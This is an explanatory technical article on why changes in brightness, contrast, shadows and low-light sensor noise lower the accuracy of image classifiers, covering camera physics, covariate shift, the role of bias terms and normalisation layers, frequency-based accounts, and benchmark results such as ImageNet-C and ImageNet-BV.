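# How changes in brightness and lighting reduce the accuracy of image classifiers

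## How lighting changes an image, and when that counts as distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through layers of arithmetic. Developers train a network by running it on labelled photographs and adjusting the numbers in its layers until its labels mostly match the human ones. The usual dataset is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, with over a million training images and a validation set of 50,000 images for testing. A network can do very well on new photographs that resemble its training images but mislabel the same objects when they are darker, brighter or half in shadow, even though a person would still name them at once.

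The network receives only a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Several steps lie between the lamp above the objects and these numbers, and lighting affects every step.

### From the scene to the pixel

A surface sends back part of the light that falls on it. For matt surfaces the result is close to a simple product of illumination, meaning the light falling on the scene with its strength, direction and colour, and reflectance, the share of that light which the material returns. *ShadingNet* (2019), a paper on separating the two factors, gives the full form:

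$$I = m(\vec{n},\vec{l})\int \rho(\lambda)\,e(\lambda)\,f(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $\rho$ is the reflectance at each wavelength $\lambda$, $e$ is the spectrum of the light source, $f$ is the sensitivity of the camera, and $m$ is a factor that depends on the angle between the surface and the light. Moving the lamp changes $m$ and swapping daylight for a filament bulb changes $e$, but neither changes $\rho$, the only term that describes the material itself.

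The amount of light leaving a surface depends on both how much light falls on it and what fraction it reflects, so that amount alone doesn't determine either one. A surface that reflects 80% of 100 units of light sends out 80 units, as does one that reflects 20% of 400 units. White paper at dusk and dark cloth in the sun can therefore give the same pixel value, and an observer uses the surroundings to tell them apart.

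Shutter speed and aperture determine exposure, the amount of light the camera records, while ISO determines how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of each setting. A slow shutter blurs whatever moves, a wide aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a high ISO tends to add noise. Most cameras have auto exposure, which sets all three automatically and is tuned for human taste. A photograph taken in a dark room may therefore have ordinary brightness (the overall level of its pixel values, which depends on illumination, exposure and processing), and blur and grain may be the only signs that the room was dark.

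Most of the grain arises because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies from shot to shot with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, which is 1% of the average at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Engineers call this shot noise, and *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out that even a perfect sensor would have it. The electronics add read noise, which does not decrease as the light dims. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) adds two smaller terms that also don't depend on the signal: banding across rows of pixels and the error from rounding to whole numbers.

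Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, a Sony study of recognition in difficult light, put the main terms into one formula. A raw value (the sensor's reading before any processing) with mean $\mu$ has the variance

$$\sigma^2 = g\alpha\mu + g^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

where $g$ is the amplification, $\alpha$ the efficiency with which photons become signal, $\sigma_d$ the noise that enters before the amplifier and $\sigma_r$ the noise that enters after it. Raising $g$ lifts the signal above $\sigma_r$ and does nothing about the other two terms, since the amplifier enlarges them along with the picture. A high ISO makes a dark scene look bright without making it clean.

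The formula also shows why a photograph darkened on a computer differs from one taken in dim light. Multiplying raw values by a quarter divides their noise by four, but cutting the actual light to a quarter only halves the shot noise and leaves the read noise unchanged. The computer-darkened photograph therefore has at most half the noise of the real one, and the gap widens with stronger darkening.

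### Clipping and the encoding curve

Once a sensor pixel is saturated, more light doesn't change its value. *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) lists saturation, along with noise, as a reason raw values mismeasure the scene. The finished image file also has a maximum value. Luminance in the world ranges from about 0.000001 candelas per square metre under starlight to 1.6 billion in direct sunlight, according to *Rawgment*. An ordinary file has 256 levels per colour to represent whatever part of that range the camera was set to capture.

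Clipping sets pixel values beyond the allowed range to the nearest limit, which loses detail. For example, multiplying three neighbouring pixels of 100, 150 and 200 by a brightness factor of 2 gives 200, 300 and 400, but the file stores 200, 255 and 255 because 255 is the maximum. The second and third pixels are now identical, so any outline between them is lost, and halving the stored values will not restore it. Darkening the original pixels by a factor of 0.5 gives 50, 75 and 100, which halves the differences between them but does not erase them. However, stored values are whole numbers, so a factor of 0.1 reduces 256 levels to about 26, and the rounding erases faint textures.

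These operations act on encoded values, which are not proportional to light. The camera starts with a raw sensor reading that is roughly proportional to light. This reading is a number of 10 to 14 bits, according to *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), and the camera applies a curve to it that gives dark tones more of the available levels, because people see finer relative differences there. In the simplest version, gamma compression, the encoded value is the light raised to the power 1/2.2. Software can approximately undo this by raising the encoded value to the power 2.2, the default that *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) gives for images in sRGB, the standard colour format of the web.

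A brightness factor of 2 doubles the encoded pixel values, which corresponds to $2^{2.2}$, or about 4.6, times as much light. For example, a pixel value of 100 represents roughly 13% of the maximum light, and a value of 200 represents 59%. Halving an encoded value corresponds to cutting the light to about 22%, while doubling the light raises encoded values by only 37%.

Yoshimura and colleagues argue that editing encoded images produces pictures that no ambient light could have produced. This is more strictly true of some edits than others. Under a pure power curve, multiplying all pixels by the same number still matches a uniform change in light, apart from clipping and noise. Adding a constant does not. For example, adding 50 to pixels of 50 and 150 gives 100 and 200, which corresponds to 4.6 times the light on the darker surface but 1.9 times on the lighter one. Real cameras also use tone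 curves that are not pure power curves, and with those even multiplication does not exactly match a physical change in light.

### Dim, underexposed, flat, tinted, shadowed

People use "bad light" to describe several conditions that affect pixels differently. Three grey patches with encoded values of 100, 150 and 200 can illustrate the differences. The figures below assume the exponent of 2.2 and leave out noise.

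| Condition | What happens | The three patches |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light | The light on the scene falls to a quarter; camera settings stay the same | 53, 80, 107 |
| Underexposure | The scene keeps its light; the shutter is open for a quarter of the time | 53, 80, 107 |
| Low contrast | Values move halfway towards their average | 125, 150, 175 |
| Change in the colour of light | The blue part of the light falls to half | red 100, 150, 200; blue 73, 109, 146 |
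| Cast shadow | The third patch alone receives a quarter of its light | 100, 150, 107 |

The first two rows agree because the sensor only counts photons, and it receives as many from a quarter of the light over the full exposure time as from the full light over a quarter of the time. The pixels of a still scene therefore don't show whether the scene was dim or the exposure was too short. The difference affects the remedy, because a longer exposure fully corrects underexposure, but in a dim scene it causes motion blur, and raising the ISO instead causes noise. Low contrast can leave the average brightness unchanged, so a check on brightness alone would miss it. Coloured light changes the ratios between channels, which matters where colour helps to identify the object.

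In the first four rows, the patches keep their order from dark to light within each colour channel. In the fifth row, which shows a shadow, the patch that was lightest is now darker than the middle one, so no single brightness factor applied to the whole image can imitate or correct the change.

In the model in *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal* (2020), a lit point reflects $R(L^d + L^a)$, where $R$ is its reflectance, $L^d$ is direct light, and $L^a$ is ambient light from the sky or other surfaces. An object that casts a shadow on the point blocks all of the direct light and some of the ambient light, so the point reflects only $aRL^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Outdoors, the remaining light comes largely from the blue sky, so the shaded region also turns bluer, as *Shadow Detection* (2013) explains. At the shadow's border is the penumbra, a strip where the object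 blocks only part of the light source. *Unveiling Deep Shadows* (2024) relates its appearance to the size of the source and the geometry of the surface. A small source makes the strip narrow, which creates an edge in the image where the object has none. *ShadingNet* treats this as a difficulty because the jump in pixel values at a strong shadow resembles a change of material.

What a network makes of a lower pixel value or an extra edge depends on its filters and its normalisation layers.

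### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in testing or use. The formal version treats images $x$ and labels $y$ as draws from a joint distribution, which factors into two parts:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The term $p(x)$ describes which images turn up and how often; $p(y\mid x)$ gives the correct label for a particular image, as a probability. In covariate shift the images change and the labelling rule does not:

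$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$$

"Covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). In semantic shift, the test images show classes that were absent from training, so $p_{\text{test}}(y) > 0$ for some label with $p_{\text{train}}(y) = 0$. This is the usual meaning in work on image classifiers, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term more broadly, to a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

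*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) ties covariate shift to generalisation, where the old labels still apply and the model should predict the right one, and semantic shift to detection, where no available label is right and the model should give none. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs should label a dim photograph of a cat "cat", but it should give no label to a photograph of a bicycle.

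A change in lighting is a standard example of covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the term with a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also uses night-time deployment as an example. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) splits the causes of an image into semantic content $s$ and covariate content $c$, and only $s$ determines the label. Lighting belongs to $c$ because dimming the light changes an image of a cat but not its label.

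Nightfall changes the scene as well as the light. Headlights come on, pavements empty and foxes appear, so the proportions of the classes change and new classes may appear. A drop in a system's accuracy at night therefore combines the effects of several shifts, and attributing the loss to light requires an experiment that holds the scene fixed.

The definition also reaches a limit when an image no longer contains information about its label. If a photograph is completely black, the object in front of the lens still has a correct label, but $p(y\mid x)$ is only the general frequency of each class. A wrong answer on such an image results from missing information and cannot count against the model. Some of Baek and colleagues' photographs, taken under extreme settings, had also lost the essential features of the object.

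A lighting change can stop being covariate shift well before the image is completely dark. Suppose a training set contains close-up crops of white balls and black balls in full light, with pixel values near 200 for white and near 50 for black. If the light drops to about a twentieth, the white balls come out near 50. A crop with that value was always a black ball in the training data but is always a white ball in the dim test data. Because the correct label for the same input has changed, this is strictly speaking no longer covariate shift. When a photograph shows more than a bare surface, the viewer can usually work out the lighting. The definition of covariate shift therefore fits most lighting changes well enough, but it fits less well as the image loses detail.

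The point at which an image becomes unreadable depends on the file as well as the scene. For *Rawgment*, annotators could not mark people precisely in the ordinary versions of the 2,800 test images, many of which were extremely dark or blurred by camera shake. They used the raw data instead, setting the processing by hand for each image and changing the settings several times to see all of it. The raw files still contained the information, but a classifier given the standard 8-bit versions receives only part of it.

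### How far outside is outside

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would be very unlikely to produce it. "Very unlikely" has no natural threshold, and for lighting this vagueness matters, because nobody trains on images from one fixed level of light. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* likens the problem to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single grain makes the difference, and grades test images by levels of shift instead of sorting them into two bins. (Another approach defines the boundary by whether a given model errs.)

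*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough count of unusually dark and bright images in ImageNet. Human annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked the ways in which it differed. They marked 515 as darker (about 1%) and 95 as brighter (about 0.2%). In a random sample of 12,000 training images, they marked 99 as darker and 7 as brighter. If that sample is representative, the full training set has about ten thousand noticeably dark photographs and well under a thousand noticeably bright ones. These numbers are probably low, because only one person judged each image, that person had sixteen possible differences to consider, and a network had picked the typical images for being easy. Still, a network trained on ImageNet has clearly seen somewhat dark photographs, and Idrissi and colleagues found that models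 did comparatively well on both the darker and the brighter images. The counts don't show whether such a network has also seen photographs taken in a hundredth of the usual light.

Larger training sets tend to cover more lighting conditions, so fewer lighting changes count as distribution shift. The standard test of image damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to alter the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, including changes to brightness and contrast. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of these alterations are no longer OOD for models trained on LAION, a vast and largely unfiltered collection of web images. They searched LAION and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance,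 which compares two sets of images by the statistics of a network's internal features. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and a new set of deliberately artificial distortions. One of these distortions is a luminance checkerboard, which makes neighbouring squares of the image alternately lighter and darker. The distances combine all kinds of damage, so they don't isolate the effect of brightness. But they mean that the same darkened photograph can be far from one model's training data and close to another's. A web-trained model's good score may therefore reflect exposure to dark pictures more than any ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

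### Measuring the loss

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct class, and top-1 error is the remainder. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1% with 1,000 equally common classes and about 6% with 16, so scores from tests with different class lists are not directly comparable. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a loss of 20 percentage points, a 25% drop in accuracy and a 100% rise in error, so a change reported in "percent" could mean any of the three.

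Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a further measure, corruption error, because some kinds of damage are harder than others. Each kind $c$ comes in five severities $s$. They add up the model's top-1 errors $E_{s,c}$ over the severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

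A value of 100% means an error rate equal to AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has reported scores of 57% on brightness and 71% on contrast. These scores understate the difference in its error rates because AlexNet itself does much worse on contrast. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reprints a table in which AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on the brightness images and 85.3% on the contrast images. Multiplying ResNet-50's scores by these figures gives error rates of about 32% on brightness and 61% on contrast. Its error on undamaged images is 23.9%, so brightness changes add roughly 8 percentage points and contrast changes add roughly 37.

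A newer network's corruption error is also lower partly because the network is more accurate in general. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of undamaged images, and the brightness corruption raises its error by 13 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a variant, relative corruption error, that compares networks by this increase. ResNet-50's increase is nearly two thirds of AlexNet's for brightness and almost nine tenths for contrast.

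## Why a classifier's output can depend on brightness

Halving every pixel value preserves the ratios between the pixels, which carry most of the information that identifies the object. A network's output can still change, because most networks add constants to the numbers they compute from an image, and these constants stay the same when the image darkens.

### Bias terms

Each unit in a simple network layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products and adds a learned constant, called the bias term. It then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small filter that slides across the image. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

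Without bias terms, a brightness factor $a > 0$ passes straight through a unit with weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$:

$$\max\Big(0,\sum_i w_i\,a x_i\Big)=a\,\max\Big(0,\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Every layer then passes on numbers that are $a$ times as large as before, so the whole network $f$ satisfies

$$f(ax)=a\,f(x).$$

When every pixel value is multiplied by the same positive number, the class scores of a network without bias terms all change by the same factor, so the top class stays the same. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) prove this for convolutional networks in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, including those with pooling layers (which take the maximum or average of neighbouring values) and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Earlier, *Convolutional networks and learning invariant to homogeneous multiplicative scalings* (2015) paired networks of this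 kind with a final stage whose output doesn't depend on the factor. The result also roughly applies to uniform dimming of the real light, apart from noise and clipping.

Dimming an image can lower a classifier's confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 4 and 2 give the first class a probability of 88%. If halving every pixel value halves the scores to 2 and 1, that probability drops to 73%.

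A bias term, which is a constant added to a score, can make a classifier's output depend on brightness. Suppose $x$ is the brightness of a patch, the score for class A is $2x-0.3$, and the score for class B is $x$. At $x=0.4$, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so the classifier outputs A. Halving the brightness to $x=0.2$ lowers the scores to 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so the classifier outputs B. The output changes at $x=0.3$, where the scores are equal. Without the constant $-0.3$, A would have the higher score at every positive brightness.

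The same reasoning extends to a deep network. If $b$ stands for all its bias terms together, then

$$f(ax;\,b)=a\,f(x;\,b/a).$$

Dimming an image to a quarter of its brightness has the same effect on the ranking of the classes as leaving the image unchanged and multiplying every bias by four. When the image is nearly black, the biases largely determine the output, which approaches the output for an entirely black image. A network without biases gives every class the same probability for a black image, but Geng and colleagues found that ordinary networks favour certain classes. The preference was strongest in ViT, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another.

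They also measured how the bias terms affected accuracy. An ImageNet ResNet-50 with biases had a top-1 accuracy of 75.4% at normal brightness, 66.7% at a brightness factor of 0.25 and 21.8% at 0.05. The version without biases stayed at 73.8% throughout, about 1.5 percentage points lower on normal images. The losses varied widely between networks. A smaller network without batch normalisation, trained on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, fell from 67.6% to 19.9% at a factor of 0.25, while a simple network for handwritten digits lost about one point. The derivation shows that biases can change the answer, but not how often they do. Networks with biases that had been trained on darkened images roughly matched the bias-free ones at factors between 0.25 and 0.01.

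A network with no bias terms is perfectly stable under darkening only in ideal conditions. Geng and colleagues multiplied pixel values by factors as small as 0.0001, which would leave only zeros in an 8-bit file, so their test must have used unrounded numbers. The usual preparation of ImageNet images also subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel. For red, the average is 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1 in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020). This subtraction works as a bias, because darkening by a factor $a$ changes $x-0.485$ to $ax-0.485$ rather than $a(x-0.485)$. A network with no bias terms is therefore still sensitive to darkening if its developers keep that step.

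### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain a second source of constants. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers in each channel, meaning the output of one filter across the image:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s}+\beta,\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. In use, it normally applies fixed values estimated from the whole training set. With fixed values, the formula rearranges to

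$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=\frac{\gamma}{s}\,z+\Big(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\Big),$$

which is a multiplication followed by a constant. The term in brackets is a bias, even in a network whose filters have none.

In a channel with $\mu=10$, $s=4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the normalization layer turns a value of 14 into +1. If the image darkens by half and the value falls to 7, the layer outputs −0.75, which ReLU turns into zero. The next layer then receives no signal from this channel, even though the pattern the filter detects is still in the image.

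Recomputing the statistics on the dark images fixes this. If every image in the batch is half as bright, the mean falls to 5 and the spread to 2, so $(7-5)/2$ is +1 again. Adding a constant to all pixels also has no effect after normalization, except near the image's borders, because it shifts the channel's values and their mean by the same amount. Once the first such layer cancels the change, all later layers receive their usual inputs.

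The correction depends on the other images in the batch. If only half of them are dark, the mean is 7.5 and the spread about 4.0. The dark image's value then becomes −0.1 and the bright image's +1.6, when both should be +1, so the correction is too weak for the dark images and also distorts the bright ones. Schneider and colleagues found the same dependence when they mixed different kinds and severities of image damage, where recomputing the statistics only reduced the error from 61.1% to 60.9%. A larger batch makes the estimated average more precise, but that average still mixes images that need different corrections. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), larger batches helped a related method on mixed damage, but its accuracy stayed below what it achieved on each kind separately. A camera that classifies one picture at a time has no batch to average over, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in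 Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls reliance on batch size unrealistic.

### Normalising each image by itself

Some layers take their statistics from a single image. Instance normalisation uses one channel at a time and group normalisation a set of channels. Layer normalisation, common in vision transformers, uses all the channels of one patch. If the incoming numbers scale with the brightness factor, their mean and spread do too, and the factor cancels whatever the other images look like:

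$$\frac{az-a\mu}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

However, darkening an image often doesn't scale all the numbers that reach a normalisation layer by the same factor. Classifiers usually subtract the average colour from the image first, so darkening also shifts each channel by a different constant. Group normalisation can't remove these constants because it subtracts one mean from several channels. Vision transformers add a learned position code to every patch before the first normalisation, and this code does not shrink when the patch darkens.

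Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The corruption error, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, was 72.4% with group normalisation, 76.7% with batch normalisation and fixed statistics, and 72.0% with no normalisation layers. They conclude that batch normalisation does not itself cause the weakness. They think the other networks' internal signals shift similarly, but that this shift is harder to correct because no layer stores the statistics separately. The averages include noise and blur, so they don't show how the three designs compare on brightness alone. The advantage of single-image statistics is clearer when conditions vary. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), networks with group or layer normalisation, which use such statistics, adapted more steadily to mixed damage than one with batch normalisation. *MixNorm* (2021)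 combines statistics estimated from each test image with a running average.

Normalising the pixels before the first layer avoids the problem of constants further in. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, subtract the image's own mean from every pixel and divide by the image's own standard deviation:

$$T(y)=\frac{y-\mathrm{mean}(y)}{\mathrm{std}(y)},\qquad T(ay+b)=T(y)\ \text{ for } a>0$$

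Any classifier that receives $T(y)$, whatever its biases, must give the same output when an image's overall brightness or contrast changes. Saied and Fleuret tested the method on noise removal, where a final step restores the original brightness, so how much it might reduce classification accuracy remains unknown. The formula turns close-ups of a plain white surface and a plain black surface into all zeros, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

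### Clipping and photon noise

All these cancellations require the dark or bright image to be a rescaled copy of the normal one. Clipping violates this because it replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) notes, for sound recordings, that the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input, but the output of clipping and the network combined does not.

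A photograph taken in dim light is not a rescaled copy either, because shot noise shrinks only with the square root of the photon count $N$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}}=\sqrt{N}.$$

When shot noise is the main source of noise, cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither a normalisation layer nor a higher ISO setting can restore it. In very dim light, read noise exceeds shot noise, and the ratio then falls in proportion to the light.

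Dim light makes it harder for a filter to detect an edge between two surfaces, because photon counts vary randomly. Suppose one pixel collects 10,000 photons on average and its neighbour on a slightly darker surface collects 9,000. The difference is 1,000 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000+9{,}000}$, or about 138, so the difference is about 7 times the standard deviation. In a hundredth of the light, the pixels collect 100 and 90 photons on average. The difference is then 10 and the standard deviation about 14, so the darker surface will often appear brighter. Averaging 100 pixels on each side of the edge restores the ratio of 7 but erases detail finer than the averaged patch. Large shapes should therefore remain recognisable in dimmer light than fine textures.

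### Shadows and directional light

A shadow multiplies different parts of the image by different factors. If each pixel $x_i$ is multiplied by its own factor $a_i$, a filter computes $\sum_i w_i a_i x_i$, and a common factor comes out of the sum only where all the $a_i$ under the filter are equal. They are equal well inside a shadow but not at its border. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour gives 0 on a plain grey wall with a value of 0.4. If a shadow lowers the right-hand pixel to 0.1, the filter gives 0.3, which a single brightness factor could not produce because any multiple of 0 is 0.

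Uneven lighting can change the top class even without a response at the border or any bias terms. Suppose the score for class A is $2u$ and the score for class B is $1.5v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the brightness of the left and right halves of an object. When both are 0.4, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. Halving both brightnesses keeps A ahead, but a shadow that halves only $u$ lowers A's score to 0.4 and leaves B's at 0.6. Normalising the whole image doesn't help here, because the shadow changes the image's mean and spread, so the correction also alters pixels outside the shadow.

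Moving a lamp can also change brightness unevenly, even without casting a shadow. On a ball, one side brightens as the other darkens. Coloured light is easier to handle, since a uniform tint multiplies each colour channel by a single factor. Saied and Fleuret point out that normalising each channel with its own statistics would account for these separate factors, although it would also remove real differences in average colour.

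### Spatial frequency

Another explanation for lighting errors is based on the kind of pattern that a lighting change adds to the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Waves with low spatial frequency vary slowly across the image and make up broad areas of light and dark, while those with high frequency make up edges and fine texture. Adding the same number to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency component, which represents the average pixel value.

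In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted original images from their damaged versions and measured how much of the difference lay at each frequency. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Random noise had much of its strength at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes were concentrated at low ones. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) found the same for ImageNet-C and also placed brightness in the low-frequency group.

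Multiplying an image's brightness by a constant scales all its spatial frequencies equally, so darkening the image weakens fine texture in the same proportion as broad areas of light and shade. The difference between the changed image and the original is mostly low-frequency because photographs are mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues hypothesized that training on noisy images makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it would handle noise better but fog and contrast changes worse. They trained a ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve). They also trained networks whose input passed through a filter that removed either high frequencies (a low-pass filter) or the very lowest ones (a high-pass filter). The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over five severities of damage.

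| Training | Undamaged | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 69.8% | 44.5% | 57.2% |
| With Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 66.9% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Behind a low-pass filter | 70.8% | 62.1% | 34.7% | 40.3% |
| Behind a high-pass filter | 75.0% | 69.2% | 49.1% | 64.6% |

Noise training lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points on contrast and fog, as the hypothesis predicts. It lowered accuracy by only 3 points on brightness, compared with 2 points on undamaged images, so the hypothesis explains little about brightness. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on contrast and fog here but lowered it slightly on all three kinds of damage in CIFAR-10.

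An experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that frequency content alone doesn't explain the effect of fog, because training on noise with the same frequency content didn't help. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog images. The network became more resistant to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the densest. Yin and colleagues suggest that photographs hold so much of their information at low frequencies that a network can't learn to ignore them as it ignores high ones. Another likely reason is that fog noise matches only the average strength of the waves, not how they line up with the picture. The change caused by a loss of contrast follows the image's own pattern, whereas fog noise is random and unrelated to the image.

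Saikia and colleagues revised the conclusion after training a network further on images with changed contrast. The network had already been trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation that blends several altered copies of each training image. Errors on fog, frost and brightness fell, while the error on undamaged images stayed at 11.8%, so training on one low-frequency change can help with others. Unlike the fog noise, the contrast changes kept the structure of each picture, which suggests that the type of change matters more than its frequency band. The contrast training also affected other frequency bands, reducing errors on some kinds of noise but increasing them on blur. Training on noise and blur increased errors on low-frequency damage, in agreement with Yin and colleagues.

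Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added waves of all frequencies to AugMix. The average error on CIFAR-10 images disturbed by single waves of moderate strength fell from 28% to 9%. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network kept or improved AugMix's gains on nearly all kinds of severe damage, but did worse on contrast and one type of noise. Becoming more resistant to low-frequency waves therefore did not make the network more resistant to contrast changes, which consist mostly of such waves. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective is.

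### Predictions for experiments

If constants inside the network cause most of the loss of accuracy, normalising each image should recover most of it on photographs darkened by software. It should recover less on photographs taken in low light, even at the same average brightness, because normalising does not remove noise or blur. Comparing the two kinds of image at equal brightness would measure how much of the loss comes from noise and blur.

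A network should mislabel very dark images mostly as the few classes it scores highest for a black image. Its confidence may not fall with its accuracy, because confidence approaches its value for a black image, which can be high. In a network without bias terms, confidence should fall steadily as the image darkens, towards the level where every class has equal probability.

Strong brightening should reduce accuracy even in networks that cancel brightness factors, because clipping destroys detail before the image reaches the first layer. For ordinary networks, the theory doesn't determine whether brightening or darkening by a given factor does more harm, because that depends on the learned constants and on how much of each picture is clipped.

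The frequency account predicts that networks trained on noisy images will do worse on contrast and fog, but it does not reliably predict the effect of brightness. For shadows, average brightness should be a poor guide to error, because a classifier can give different labels to two pictures of an object with the same average brightness if the shadow falls on different parts of the object.

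## Accuracy when photographs are brightened or darkened by software

A simple way to test these predictions is to brighten or darken labelled photographs by multiplying their pixel values, then run the classifier again. The objects, viewpoint and labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the edit. However, the edit doesn't reproduce the noise and blur of photographs taken in a dark room.

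### A sweep from half to nearly three times the brightness

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, took 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made 24 altered copies of each, which gave 1.2 million images. They named the set ImageNet-BV, for "brightness variation". Each copy follows the formula

$$X_B=\mathrm{Clip}\big(X\,(1+B/10)\big)$$

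where $X$ stands for the red, green and blue values of the original and $B$ runs from −5 to 19. The brightness factor therefore runs from 0.5 to 2.9 in steps of 0.1. Because pixel values are encoded, this range corresponds to anything from 22% of the original light to about ten times as much. A single factor for the whole image cannot produce a cast shadow, so despite the paper's title the results concern overall brightness only.

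The six networks are convolutional and were pretrained on ImageNet. AlexNet is the oldest. VGG19 stacks many layers of small filters, and GoogleNet runs filters of several sizes side by side. MobileNet is a lightweight network for phones. ResNet50 has skip connections, and DenseNet feeds every layer the output of all earlier ones. The table gives their top-1 accuracy in percent at nine of the 25 levels.

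| Brightness factor | ResNet50 | DenseNet | VGG19 | MobileNet | GoogleNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.99 | 78.99 | 76.14 | 73.85 | 72.24 | 58.34 |
| 0.7 | 84.17 | 81.81 | 80.51 | 78.58 | 75.11 | 67.32 |
| 0.9 | 85.49 | 82.06 | 82.00 | 80.35 | 76.01 | 70.86 |
| 1.0 (original) | 85.75 | 82.15 | 82.52 | 80.70 | 75.85 | 71.61 |
| 1.2 | 84.39 | 80.89 | 81.01 | 79.13 | 75.02 | 69.97 |
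| 1.5 | 80.57 | 77.32 | 76.19 | 74.53 | 72.78 | 63.49 |
| 2.0 | 71.64 | 69.31 | 65.62 | 64.44 | 66.45 | 48.60 |
| 2.5 | 61.59 | 60.11 | 53.90 | 53.95 | 58.85 | 35.84 |
| 2.9 | 53.92 | 53.21 | 45.39 | 46.31 | 53.00 | 28.52 |

Small changes in brightness, by factors of 0.8 to 1.2, reduce each network's accuracy by at most about two percentage points. At a factor of 2.9, ResNet50 loses 32 points and AlexNet loses 43, so AlexNet mislabels 60% of the photographs it originally classified correctly.

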